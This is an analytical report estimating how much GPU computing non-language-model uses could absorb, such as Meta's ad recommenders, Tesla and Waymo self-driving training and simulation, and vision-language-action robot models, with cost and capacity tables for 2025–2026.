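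Advertisers are a more likely source of income for now, since one generated clip can sell products to millions of viewers. In late 2025, Meta said its video generation tools were bringing in revenue at a rate of $10 billion a year. That figure probably counts spending on advertisements made with the tools, not fees for generating video, so it is a poor guide to how much computing they use. By mid-2026, 9 million small businesses used at least one of Meta's AI tools for making advertisements, though many of those tools produce only text or images. If all 9 million businesses made ten five-second clips a week, they would need about 63,000 H100s at the slower speed. That is a sizeable cluster, but less than 3% of what Meta owned at the end of 2025.

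### Games and workstations

Computer games were the main market for GPUs long before language models existed. A game running at 60 frames a second on a 4K screen has to compute the colour of about 500 million pixels a second. Designers and engineers use similar cards in workstations to display buildings, machines and film scenes. In his 2026 keynote, Huang traced the origins of CUDA to NVIDIA's GeForce gaming cards and called GeForce the company's greatest marketing campaign because it won future customers while they were still young (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026).

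Gamers can't directly use data-centre GPUs such as the H100 at home. Each player needs only one card, and the H100 has no display output. Cloud gaming uses GPUs in data centres, but it works best on chips with graphics circuits that the H100 mostly lacks.

A fall in language-model demand might help gaming sales a little by making memory, and therefore gaming computers, cheaper. AI data centres compete for memory from the same factories, and NVIDIA blamed higher memory and system prices for the weaker consumer demand it reported in May 2026. But games and workstations are now part of a segment that brings in only 7% of NVIDIA's revenue, so even a strong recovery would replace little of the lost revenue.

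### How independent these uses are of language models

Advertising pays for recommenders, and this income doesn't depend on language models. Advertising made up 98% of Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and it grew because Meta showed 10% more advertisements at 14% higher prices. AI companies buy advertisements too, but online shops contributed most to the growth in late 2025, the last quarter for which Meta gave a detailed account. If chatbots and coding agents stopped earning money, Meta would still need to choose advertisements for billions of people.

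But the same income also pays for Meta's language models, which have become expensive. Meta (2026) reported that its costs rose by 68% in the year to the third quarter, partly because of legal settlements, and that its operating margin halved to 20%. In *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, Gerut (2026) reports that capital spending nearly doubled over the same period and that, with this spending included, Meta spent more cash than it brought in. If Meta lost confidence in language models, it could cut its spending on chips sharply without affecting its advertising business.

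Meta's recommenders might then need few new chips for some time. On the outside estimates, about half of the company's 2.3 million H100-equivalents were doing other work at the end of 2025, mostly on language models and other generative AI. Moving those chips to recommenders would double the computing available to them without Meta buying any more. Its coming MTIA 450 and 500 chips would add to the supply. Meta is building them mainly for generative AI but says they can also train and run recommenders. Advertising could therefore keep Meta's existing chips in use while the company's orders from NVIDIA fell close to zero.

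How soon the orders recovered would depend on how much more computing recommenders could use profitably. Li said in January 2026 that Meta was short of computing capacity and that its largest advertising models could benefit from more. In July she said that extra capacity had been extremely valuable for expanding Reels, Instagram's short videos. Both statements suggest that some of the spare chips would be useful for recommenders. But Meta was also justifying record spending to investors, and it has not published how quickly the gains shrink as a model grows.

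Recommenders are also becoming less technically separate from language models. Meta now runs every public Reel and feed post on Instagram through a language model, which labels its topic and tone for the recommender. It has also begun using language models to match advertisements to people, and early trials of models that infer users' preferences produced 1% more actions in advertisers' apps. This computing, which counts as other demand, would probably survive a collapse in chatbot revenue, since Meta could keep running the models it already has. But the recommenders would no longer get a better language model every few months, so there would be one less reason to keep buying faster chips.

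## Self-driving cars

Unlike recommender systems, driverless cars still earn very little, so their developers pay for GPUs out of car sales, a parent company's profits or investors' money. They train the software in data centres on recordings from cars, then test it there in replayed and simulated traffic. The finished version runs on a computer in each car, so spare data-centre GPUs could do only the training and testing.

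### From camera frames to a steering command

Many self-driving systems split the work into steps. Perception software finds the lanes and road users around the car, prediction software estimates where those road users will go, and planning software chooses a path. A controller then turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking commands.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published detailed research on these steps. *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a perception network that merges readings from cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, into one map seen from above. The network draws a box around every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist to show its position, size and heading.

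*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel et al., 2025) covers prediction and planning. Its network receives the last five seconds of traffic as 673 tokens rather than as camera images. The tokens describe road lines, traffic lights and the movements of road users. The network predicts the next 11 seconds as a series of small movements, much as a language model predicts the next word. To plan, it generates 128 possible paths for the car and picks one that lies close to the others and makes good progress along the route. The simulated car follows that path for a tenth of a second before the network repeats the process.

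The largest network in the study has 118 million parameters, so generating 128 paths ten times a second takes about 4.5 trillion operations a second, less than 0.5% of an H100's peak 16-bit speed.

### How end-to-end networks changed the training load

An end-to-end network replaces most of these steps with a single model that takes in camera images and outputs a path or a steering command. Tesla moved to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). The design lets the planner use details that a box leaves out, such as which way a pedestrian is looking. It also lets the model learn from what human drivers did, without anyone labelling the objects in the video.

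The disadvantage is that each example contains a lot of data. If a car has eight one-megapixel cameras and their pictures are divided into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each moment of driving becomes about 31,000 patches. If the network's input covers ten moments from the last five seconds, it has to process about 310,000 patches, over 460 times as many as the 673 tokens in Waymo's study.

Switching to end-to-end networks can plausibly multiply the training load by thousands. By a rough estimate, Waymo's largest prediction network could go once through all 541 million training examples in at most 230 H100 GPU-hours. An end-to-end network with 10 billion parameters would need about 7 million GPU-hours for the same number of examples, though this is probably too high for a network of that size because real systems compress their images heavily. Both estimates assume that training takes about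 six operations per parameter for every token and that an H100 runs at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed.

Perception falls between the two. Li and colleagues trained networks of up to 500 million parameters on 50 million examples, using just over 10²² operations in total, or about 7,000 H100 GPU-hours. Preparing the data may well have taken more GPU time than the training. People labelled only a small part of it, and a separate network trained on that part labelled the rest, which came from a collection that includes 47.2 billion camera images. If that network processed 100 images a second on one H100, labelling all 47.2 billion would take about 130,000 GPU-hours.

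### Replaying and simulating traffic

The cheapest way to test new driving software is to replay a recording and compare the software's proposed path with the one the human driver took. This is an open-loop test, because the software's choices don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, its choices do affect what follows, so if the software brakes early, the simulator has to calculate where the car ends up and how the driver behind reacts.

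Waymo's closed-loop test combines recorded road users with simulated ones that react to the car. Each scenario lasts 30 seconds, and the network draws 128 paths every tenth of a second, or 38,400 per scenario. A scenario counts as a failure if the car crashes, or if it travels much further or much less far than the human driver did.

Developers also use simulators for training. In reinforcement learning, the software tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) credits an upgrade to its reinforcement learning with better handling of rare situations, but does not mention how much of this training takes place in simulation. In self-play, copies of the same software drive all the cars and learn from one another. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) notes that photorealistic simulators are often too slow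 for self-play, so developers use abstract ones that represent traffic as objects and lanes. In Gigaflow, one such simulator, the software drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. The newer study used a similar method but did not match that result.

The type of simulator largely determines how many GPUs this work could occupy. Road crashes kill roughly one American per 100 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that its cars beat that rate, a developer would need them to drive about 300 million miles without a death, which would take 10 million hours at 30 miles an hour. The table estimates the cost of simulating that distance once.

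| What the simulator produces | H100 GPU-hours | Time on 230,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and lanes | 450,000 | 2 hours |
| Rendered camera images | 10 million | 2 days |
| Camera images from a video generator | 6.7 billion | over 3 years |

The first row covers only the planning network, running at a tenth of an H100's peak speed. The second assumes that one GPU can render all eight camera views in real time. The third multiplies the earlier estimate of seven minutes for a five-second clip by eight, the number of cameras.

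Developers would not simulate every mile this way, since most miles are uneventful. Generating only the most difficult 1% would cut the three years to about 12 days. Still, simulating what the cameras see is the most likely way for self-driving cars to use a very large number of GPUs. Cost and realism still limit self-play with simulated sensors, according to *SimScale* (2025). H100s are also poorly suited to conventional rendering, as they are to cloud gaming, so spare language-model chips would suit the third row better than the second.

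### Tesla's Cortex clusters

Tesla publishes more about its training computers than other carmakers do. Its main cluster, Cortex, had the computing power of 81,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2025, according to Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost*. In its first-quarter 2026 update, Tesla listed that cluster, now called Cortex 1, at over 100,000 H100-equivalents and a second one, Cortex 2, at over 130,000. But Cortex 2 was still in what Tesla calls "early ramp", and Tesla says in a footnote that such figures include expected capacity. Tesla therefore probably had far fewer than 230,000 H100-equivalents running in the spring.

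In July, Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) listed both clusters as in production, though Cortex 2 was due to grow further during the year. It gave their sizes in megawatts instead, with over 90 megawatts for Cortex 1 and over 115 for Cortex 2. Comparing the two updates gives about 0.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Tesla plans to reach 400 megawatts by the end of 2026, according to 财联社's *特斯拉Q3财报* (2026), a Chinese news report on Tesla's third-quarter results. At the same ratio, that would be about 450,000 H100-equivalents, or more if the new chips are more efficient.

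Tesla also uses Cortex 2 to develop software for its humanoid robot, Optimus. It is working on "Digital Optimus" too, a system that automates office work on a computer. Any computing for that system would count as language-model demand. Tesla doesn't publish how it divides its clusters among cars, Optimus and Digital Optimus.

Tesla has changed its spending plans more than its computing target. Its quarterly filing puts 2026 capital spending "in excess of $20 billion", down from the forecast of more than $25 billion it had held since April (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B*). Tesla spent $13.0 billion in the first nine months, so reaching the old figure would have required about $12 billion in the last quarter, more than double its highest quarterly spending so far.

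The cut does not show that Tesla wants fewer GPUs. The company did not say what it would spend less on, Reuters reported in *Tesla cuts spending before potential SpaceX deal even as Musk bets future* (2026). Besides computing, the budget also pays for robotaxis, robot production, a chip factory and solar manufacturing, finance chief Vaibhav Taneja said in July, according to CFO Dive.

The computing target looks hard to reach within the smaller budget, however. Going from 205 to 400 megawatts means adding about 217,000 H100-equivalents, or 94,000 GPUs as fast as the B200. These would cost $9.4 billion at the $100,000 per GPU assumed earlier for Meta, which includes the server, network and building. Tesla plans to spend about $11.7 billion in total in the second half of the year. At $50,000 per GPU, they would take 40% of that budget, which is more plausible. Tesla could also lease equipment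 or pay later. At the end of September, it had booked $3.7 billion of equipment and construction that it had not yet paid for. If it does none of these, it will probably not reach the target until 2027.

### Waymo, Chinese carmakers and NVIDIA's customers

Waymo trains its models on Google's TPUs, so its growth adds to demand for accelerators but not to NVIDIA's sales. Waymo does not publish its total computing capacity, and its research papers are a poor guide to it because they describe single experiments, not the hundreds of runs behind a commercial service.

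Chinese carmakers usually state their computing capacity in exaflops. One exaflop is a million trillion operations a second. In 2025 Xpeng announced 10 exaflops and Li Auto 13. If they meant 16-bit operations, these figures equal roughly 10,000 and 13,000 H100s, far below Tesla's clusters at the time. Both companies have probably expanded since.

Car and robot developers together bought at most $6.7 billion of NVIDIA's data-centre equipment in the twelve months to April 2026, according to the earlier estimate based on the company's physical AI revenue. At $50,000 for a GPU as fast as a B300, including its share of the server and network, that would buy about 310,000 H100-equivalents. Tesla's clusters grew by about 150,000 between the autumn of 2025 and the following summer, which leaves perhaps 150,000 a year at most for all the other carmakers, suppliers and robot companies that buy from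 NVIDIA.

The next table estimates the industry's total computing capacity on generous assumptions. These are that Waymo has as much capacity as Tesla, and that ten Chinese carmakers have about three times what Xpeng had in 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 450,000 | Its 400-megawatt target |
| Waymo | 450,000 | Assumed equal to Tesla |
| Ten Chinese carmakers | 300,000 | Assumed 30,000 each |
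| All others | 200,000 | Assumed |
| Total | 1.4 million | |

The total is 7% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Its share will fall by the end of 2026, to about 3.5% if the stock only doubles.

At 0.9 kilowatts each, 1.4 million H100-equivalents need about 1.3 gigawatts, only slightly more than Meta's Prometheus cluster for language models. SpaceX, which owns the language-model developer xAI, said in October that it was confident of adding 10 gigawatts of computing in 2027, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on its earnings call. SpaceX may fall short, and it may rent some of the capacity to others, but even a tenth of the planned addition would nearly match the training capacity of the whole self-driving industry.

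### The computer in the car

A car's computer has to respond within a fraction of a second, on limited power and without relying on a mobile connection. An uncompressed end-to-end network would be hard to run within these limits. A network of one billion parameters that processes 31,000 image patches ten times a second does about 625 trillion operations a second, nearly two thirds of an H100's peak 16-bit speed.

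Developers therefore train a large model in the data centre and use its outputs to train a smaller one, a method called distillation. Li and colleagues do this for Waymo's perception networks. Tesla did the same in mid-2026 for cars with its older AI3 computer, giving them a "lite" version of the software written for the newer AI4. This lets a developer spend heavily on training without putting a more expensive computer in every car.

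The annual market for in-car computers is the number of vehicles fitted with them times the price per vehicle. If a robotaxi needs $10,000 of computing hardware, including a backup, building 100,000 of them in a year would create $1 billion of demand, or 0.2% of NVIDIA's annual revenue at its October 2026 pace. If an ordinary car needs $1,000 of hardware, fitting 10 million of them, about a ninth of the world's annual sales, would create $10 billion of demand, or 2.2%. Even at double the assumed prices, the larger market would be less than 5% of NVIDIA's revenue.

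Much of that money would not go to NVIDIA. Tesla designs its own in-car chips, and Samsung and TSMC are to manufacture the next one, AI5. Tesla delivered 486,532 cars in the third quarter, according to Tesla (2026), and about 1.74 million over four quarters. In the 10-million-car case, it would account for about $1.7 billion of the $10 billion. Nio and Xpeng have also designed their own chips, and Huawei supplies other Chinese brands. If Chinese companies' own chips went into another 3 million cars, about $5.3 billion would remain, and NVIDIA would have to compete for it with Qualcomm, Mobileye and others.

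The robotaxi case is worse for NVIDIA because Tesla, which designs its own in-car computers, is one of the companies most likely to build 100,000 robotaxis. If Tesla built half of them, the $1 billion would fall to $500 million, and then to about $100 million a year once the fleet stopped growing and each car needed a new computer only every five years.

Faster in-car chips don't necessarily mean higher spending either. Tesla's AI5 chip has roughly ten times the computing power of AI4, according to *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026), but Tesla makes such gains by designing a better chip, not by paying ten times as much per car. Upgrades of older cars could add some demand, but Tesla has been reluctant to commit to them. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that in October the company did not answer a popular shareholder question about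 upgrading its older computers.

### Whether driving needs ever more computation

The best published evidence that more computing improves self-driving cars is Waymo's 2025 study. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 networks on up to 447,000 hours of human driving, using amounts of computing that varied more than a hundredfold. Prediction errors and failures in closed-loop simulation both fell steadily as computing increased. The simulation result matters more because many earlier studies had found that better predictions did not lead to better driving.

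The same study shows that with ten times as much computing for training, the best driving network is about four times as large and trains on almost three times as many examples. The best driving network has only about a fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model trained with the same amount of computing. A developer can therefore use a lot of computing in training and still end up with a network small enough to run in a car.

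Evidence from outside Waymo is similar but comes from smaller experiments. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites research on end-to-end driving in which performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, so each further improvement of the same size takes ten times as much data. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) studies the same question for networks that generate driving video. Its 5,500 hours are about three times as much public data as comparable models had used, but only about 1% of what Waymo used.

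Self-driving models already show signs of diminishing returns. In Waymo's prediction study, improvement slowed at the largest amounts of compute, and a formula that assumes a fixed minimum error fitted the results better than one that doesn't. The cause could be real unpredictability in traffic, repeated use of the same data, or details lost when the perception software reduces a scene to boxes. An end-to-end network like Tesla's would avoid that loss of detail, so the limit may not apply to it. Li and colleagues also found diminishing returns in perception, even though their network reads camera images. They suspect that the automatic labels contain errors and that much of the driving data is similar.

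Even if the failure rate has no fixed minimum, it could fall too slowly. Suppose ten times as much computing halves the number of failures. Making a car a thousand times safer would then take ten tenfold increases, or 10 billion times as much computing. No developer could pay for that, so the last improvements would have to come from better data, sensors or training methods.

Choosing the data well helps a lot, because dangerous situations are rare. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a study in which adding rare scenarios improved driving more than adding randomly chosen data of the same kind. Tesla has plenty of ordinary driving to draw on. If its 1.74 million FSD users each drove for an hour a day, they would produce several times as many hours in one day as Waymo used in its whole study. The few useful minutes are hard to find. Searching for them also takes computing,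 but much of the search can run in the cars, and training on a small selection takes far less computing than training on everything.

Regulators can hold back a fleet however much computing power its owner has. Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, in Austin on 3 September 2026. The US road safety regulator then sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified the car, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*. By the end of September, Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles) without a driver, less than 1% of the 300 million miles needed to show a low death rate. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 300 million miles in about three weeks. Large-scale simulation is therefore most useful before a fleet exists, and demand for it could fall once real driving provides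 the evidence.

Money may be the tightest limit. If each of Tesla's 1.74 million FSD users paid $100 a month, the company would collect about $2.1 billion a year. Buying 450,000 H100s at $25,000 each would cost $2.8 billion a year over four years, before electricity, buildings and engineers. Newer chips might halve that, but $1.4 billion would still be two thirds of the subscription income. Tesla's operating profit in the third quarter was only $718 million, 56% less than a year before, so its present business could not easily support a much larger cluster. The 100,000 robotaxis would change this by bringing in $5 billion a year at $1 a mile, if every mile were paid, though the cars, cleaning, insurance and electricity would take much of it.

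For now, Tesla's computing budget depends on investors who expect such a fleet, and it may soon depend on revenue from language models too. Tesla and SpaceX have set up committees to discuss a merger. If they combine, a fall in xAI's revenue would leave less money for training Tesla's driving software, but it would also free far more chips than that software uses today.

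## Robots

Like a self-driving car, a robot turns camera images into movement, but it has to touch objects instead of avoiding them. Millions of drivers record training data for self-driving cars, and robots have no comparable source. This shortage of data has kept robot training small, more than any shortage of GPUs.

### From camera images to movement

A conventional robot starts with perception, using a detection network to draw boxes around objects, as a self-driving car does. It can measure distance with two cameras side by side, because a near object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one. If the cameras are 6 centimetres apart and have a focal length of 600 pixels, an object that shifts by 36 pixels is 600 × 6 ÷ 36 = 100 centimetres away. An error of one pixel changes the result by about 3 centimetres, enough to make the robot miss the handle of a cup.

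The robot must also locate its own hand. Sensors measure the angle of each joint, and software calculates the hand's position from those angles and the lengths of the arm's segments. The software also converts the cup's position into the arm's coordinates and calculates the joint angles that would put the hand there. Hundreds of times a second, a controller compares each joint's actual angle with its target and adjusts the motor to reduce the difference.

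A cheap processor can do all of this except run the detection network, so the world's existing robots add very little to GPU demand. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted 5 million industrial robots in factories in 2025, but most repeat movements that engineers programmed in advance. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026) reports that factories have run robots this way for decades on small embedded computers.

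### How a vision-language-action model works

A robot that follows programmed movements can fail to pick up a cup that isn't in its expected place. A vision-language-action model (VLA) handles this by replacing most of the separate steps with one network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, a 2023 Google model. Developers start with a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, so it can recognise a cup, and then train it on recordings of robots at work.

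NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a model of this kind for humanoid robots, with 2.2 billion parameters. It produces movements in four steps:

1. An image network turns each camera picture, 224 pixels square, into 64 tokens.
2. A small language model processes these tokens together with the instruction, such as "pick up the cucumber". The output of its twelfth layer goes to a second network, the action module. Stopping there, before the final layer, made the model both faster and more successful.
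3. The action module receives the robot's current joint positions and 16 random movements. It refines the random movements in four passes, using the language model's output as a guide.
4. The robot carries out the resulting 16 movements at 120 a second, while the model prepares the next batch.

NVIDIA trained the action module by mixing recorded movements with random noise in varying proportions and having the network predict how to remove the noise.

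An L40, a data-centre GPU, takes 64 milliseconds to compute a batch of 16 movements. The batch lasts 133 milliseconds, so the robot keeps moving smoothly even though the model runs only a few times a second. Other models are slower. On the same gaming card, π0, a model from the start-up Physical Intelligence, takes 73 milliseconds to produce 50 movements, while MolmoAct2 takes 420 milliseconds for 30, according to *H-VLA*.

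Small language models are good enough for robotics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) describes robotics as only weakly dependent on the most advanced language models, so slower progress in language models would do robot developers little direct harm.

### How much computing training takes

Training a robot model takes very little computing compared with training a language model. *RotVLA* (2026) trained on eight H200s for 50 hours, and *TBD-VLA* (2026) used about 1,600 GPU-hours on A100s. Another model trained on videos of everyday human activity for two days on eight H100s, before its final training on robot data (*Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos*, 2025).

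NVIDIA has done the largest of these runs. GR00T N1 took about 50,000 H100 GPU-hours to train. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model for robots with human-like hands on 256 GB200 GPUs for 100,000 steps. If each step took one to five seconds, the run used about 7,000 to 36,000 GB200 GPU-hours.

The table converts these figures into H100 GPU-hours, treating a GB200 GPU as equal to 2.3 H100s. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, that would take 350 million H100 GPU-hours.

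| Model | Training data | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Human activity video model | Videos of everyday activity | 384 |
| RotVLA | Over 1,700 hours of robot and human recordings | 400 |
| TBD-VLA | 160,268 robot recordings | about 500 |
| EgoScale, first stage | 20,854 hours of human video | 16,000–82,000 |
| GR00T N1 | 88 hours from NVIDIA's own robots, plus public, simulated and generated data | 50,000 |
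| Grok 4 (language model) | | 350 million |

Training Grok 4 took about 7,000 times as much computing as training GR00T N1, and newer language models have probably used more. Developers also use computing for experiments and failed attempts, not just final training runs. But even if 100 developers each completed a run the size of GR00T N1's every week, they would need only about 30,000 H100s running constantly, or 0.15% of the computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

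### Why data has been the limit

Language models learn from text that people had already written, but robot data hardly existed until developers began recording it. They usually do this by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task. In one project, DROID, 50 people at 13 institutions spent a year recording 76,000 attempts, according to Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026). The paper also cites an estimate that the largest teleoperation datasets amount to about a year of robot experience, while a person would need 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train a vision-language model.

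Recording is also expensive compared with training. If an operator, a robot and the space they need cost $50 an hour, the roughly 10,000 hours of recordings behind π0 would cost $500,000. GR00T N1's training would cost about $72,000 at the earlier price of $1.43 per H100 GPU-hour.

A developer with spare GPUs could train for longer on the same recordings, but this soon stops helping. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, models trained on less data began to memorise their examples and got worse at predicting new ones. *Mind to Hand* (2025) found that a formula for how repeated text loses value in language-model training also predicted the results of repeating robot data.

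*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) most clearly separates the effect of more data from the effect of more compute. The experiment increased the amount of human video in four stages, up to 7,831 hours, while keeping the number of training steps, and therefore the compute, fixed. The robot's success rate rose at every stage. The experiment tested only four tasks with 20 trials each, so the size of each gain is uncertain.

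Human video could ease the data shortage, because recording it requires a head-mounted camera but no robot. In one study that *Physical AI* covers, an hour of human video contained about 1,400 demonstrations of a task, compared with 135 from an hour of teleoperation. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that in EgoScale, the average task score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours. The score gained about 0.09 with each doubling, a trend that can't continue for long because a perfect score is 1.

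Some results do suggest that computing matters in its own right. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, pooled published experiments and found that robot performance improves predictably with model size and computing as well as data. *RoboJEPA* (2026) trained models that predict what a robot will see next. A curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the lower errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. The start-up Generalist AI, which has collected over 270,000 hours of real manipulation data, reported that models with about a billion parameters stopped improving as it added data, while models with 7 billion or more kept improving.

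The last two results measure prediction errors, which can be a poor guide to whether a robot completes its task. *Physical AI* cites a study in which the version of a model with the lowest error performed significantly worse than the best version, but in EgoScale, lower errors went with better performance on real robots. Generalist AI's result is also consistent with data being the first limit, since model size became a problem only once the company had far more data than anyone else had reported.

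Even with much more data, training robot models would take far less computing than training language models. Based on the high estimate for EgoScale, training on 270,000 hours of data would take up to 1.1 million H100 GPU-hours if computing grows in proportion to data. A model ten times as large would take up to 11 million, or 3% of the computing used to train Grok 4. Developers also have a reason to stick to small models, because the models must respond in time on hardware that a robot's buyer can afford. Most leading robot models have between 5 and 14 billion parameters, according to Chiam and colleagues.

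### Simulating robots in parallel

Developers can also use GPUs to create the data they lack. In a physics simulator, the programmer describes the robot's joints, motors and weight, along with the objects around it. The simulator calculates forces, contacts and movements in steps of a few milliseconds. The same equations apply to every copy of the robot, so a GPU can simulate thousands of copies at once, much as it calculates the entries of a matrix. Simulating 4,096 robots at normal speed for one hour produces almost six months of practice. Reinforcement learning needs practice on this scale because the robot starts with nearly random movements.

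A simulator can also turn a few human demonstrations into many. For GR00T N1, NVIDIA cut a small set of demonstrations into segments, adapted each segment to new object positions, replayed the result in simulation and kept only the successful attempts. In 11 hours this produced 780,000 attempts, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstration, which would cost $325,000 at $50 an hour.

To produce the successful attempts alone, the simulator had to match the output of about 590 robots working at normal speed. Even if each GPU had simulated only one robot at that speed, the successful attempts would have taken about 6,500 GPU-hours, or 13% of what GR00T N1's training took. Failed attempts would have added to that, but simulators usually fit many more robots on a GPU.

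Simulated data is less useful than real data, especially where friction or soft materials matter. In one comparison cited in *Physical AI*, just under 1,600 simulated examples were as useful as 200 real ones. The simulated scenes closely matched the real ones, so the ratio could be much worse for other tasks.

### Generating experience with world models

A world model is a network trained on video to predict what happens next. It takes the current camera image and a planned movement and generates video of the result. It learns how friction and cloth behave from the training video, so it needs no description of them, but it can also generate events that could not happen.

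*SC3-Eval* (2026) reports the compute used by a world model for testing robot software without a robot. The model was trained from the smallest of NVIDIA's Cosmos3 video models on 32 GB200 GPUs for about 2.2 days, or 1,700 GPU-hours. It generates 24 frames in 2.3 seconds on one GB200 GPU. An hour of video at 30 frames a second would take about 2.9 GPU-hours to generate.

Generating 270,000 hours of video at that rate would take about 780,000 GB200 GPU-hours, equal to 1.8 million on H100s. That is more than the 1.1 million estimated for training on the same amount of data, so generating video could become a larger use of GPUs than training on it. But the volumes would have to be much larger to matter to the market. Developers would need to generate about 1.3 billion hours a year to occupy a million H100s, or 5% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025.

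So far they have used generated video more modestly. NVIDIA expanded 88 hours of robot recordings into 827 hours for GR00T N1, using a language model to filter out videos that did not follow the instruction. Training world models is also starting to take fewer GPUs. DreamDojo, a 14-billion-parameter world model, used 256 H100s for the first stage of training and 128 for the second. *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) reached similar quality with eight H200s by adapting an existing video generator.

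Amazon's cloud business hopes to rent out the computing for this work. Sri Elaprolu, one of its directors, said in December 2026 that simulation and testing need large amounts of computing and that some world-model developers had begun using Amazon's Trainium chips (智东西, *云计算大厂物理AI布局公开！自研AI芯片被世界模型用上，超百万台机器人部署经验开放*, 2026). Some of the growth in robot simulation could therefore create demand for chips other than GPUs, as Waymo's growth does.

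### Robot shipments and forecasts

Estimates of how many humanoid robots companies sell vary widely. Smart Analytics Global, a research firm, counted 19,100 worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to GDN Online. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that another firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that a Chinese industry committee claimed over 40,000 for China alone. The committee exists to promote the industry, and trackers may also differ on whether to count a robot with arms and wheels as a humanoid.

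In the most recent count, Counterpoint Research found that more than 16,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months (Vedomosti, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026). Omdia, another research firm, counted about 13,000 in all of 2025, so shipments are growing very fast.

Many of these robots do not yet do ordinary work. Entertainment, performance, research and data production accounted for over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. TechNode (2026) reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%. The two figures can both be right if commercial uses include entertainment and performance.

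Humanoids are also a small part of the robot market. According to IFR, factories installed over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and companies sold almost 250,000 professional service robots, mostly for jobs such as moving goods. Unitree, one of the two largest humanoid makers, sold 33,294 four-legged robots between 2023 and 2025 but only 5,632 humanoids, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026).

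Smart Analytics Global expects 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 a year by 2030. Omdia expects sales of advanced robots to pass a million a year by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026). Both firms sell research to companies that benefit from excitement about robots. Investment banks also benefit from it, because they earn fees when robot makers sell shares. Ngo (2026) reports in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* that RBC Capital Markets put the humanoid market at $9 trillion by 2050. That is an estimate of the "addressable" market, meaning what companies could sell if every potential customer bought, so it is of little use for predicting GPU sales.

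Forecasters with an interest in high numbers can still forecast too low. Morgan Stanley expected Chinese companies to sell about 28,000 humanoids in 2026. If China kept the 95% share that IDC found, its companies had already sold about 36,000 by the end of September.

### The computer inside the robot

NVIDIA's main computer for advanced robots is Jetson Thor. Its T5000 module has 128 gigabytes of memory and uses up to 130 watts. NVIDIA launched the module in 2025 at $2,999 in bulk and raised the price to $4,999 in July 2026 (Notebookcheck, *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*). NVIDIA gave no reason, but industry observers blamed rising memory prices. The increase raises NVIDIA's revenue per robot without adding computing power.

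A million robots a year would have brought NVIDIA $3 billion at the old price and would bring in $5 billion at the new one, or about 1.1% of its total sales at the October 2026 pace. To match the $107.6 billion of data-centre products it sold in that quarter, NVIDIA would have to sell 21.5 million modules at the new price, down from 36 million at the old one. Actual sales are far smaller. If all 16,000 humanoids from the third quarter had carried a T5000, they would have added $80 million.

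The average price per robot could also fall. NVIDIA plans two cheaper Thor modules for early 2027, with 16 and 32 gigabytes of memory, according to ServeTheHome, and that is enough memory for many robots. Robots would also use little of the capacity of the factories that make AI chips. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a million Thor-sized chips would take only about 10,000 silicon wafers a year, a negligible number next to the wafers used for data-centre GPUs.

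### When robots call on a data centre

Instead of processing its camera images on board, a robot can send them to a GPU elsewhere and carry only a small computer for balance and safety. Limited battery power is a strong reason to do this. A humanoid's battery stores about 2 kilowatt-hours and the robot draws a few hundred watts in normal use, while a recent data-centre GPU draws over 1.2 kilowatts.

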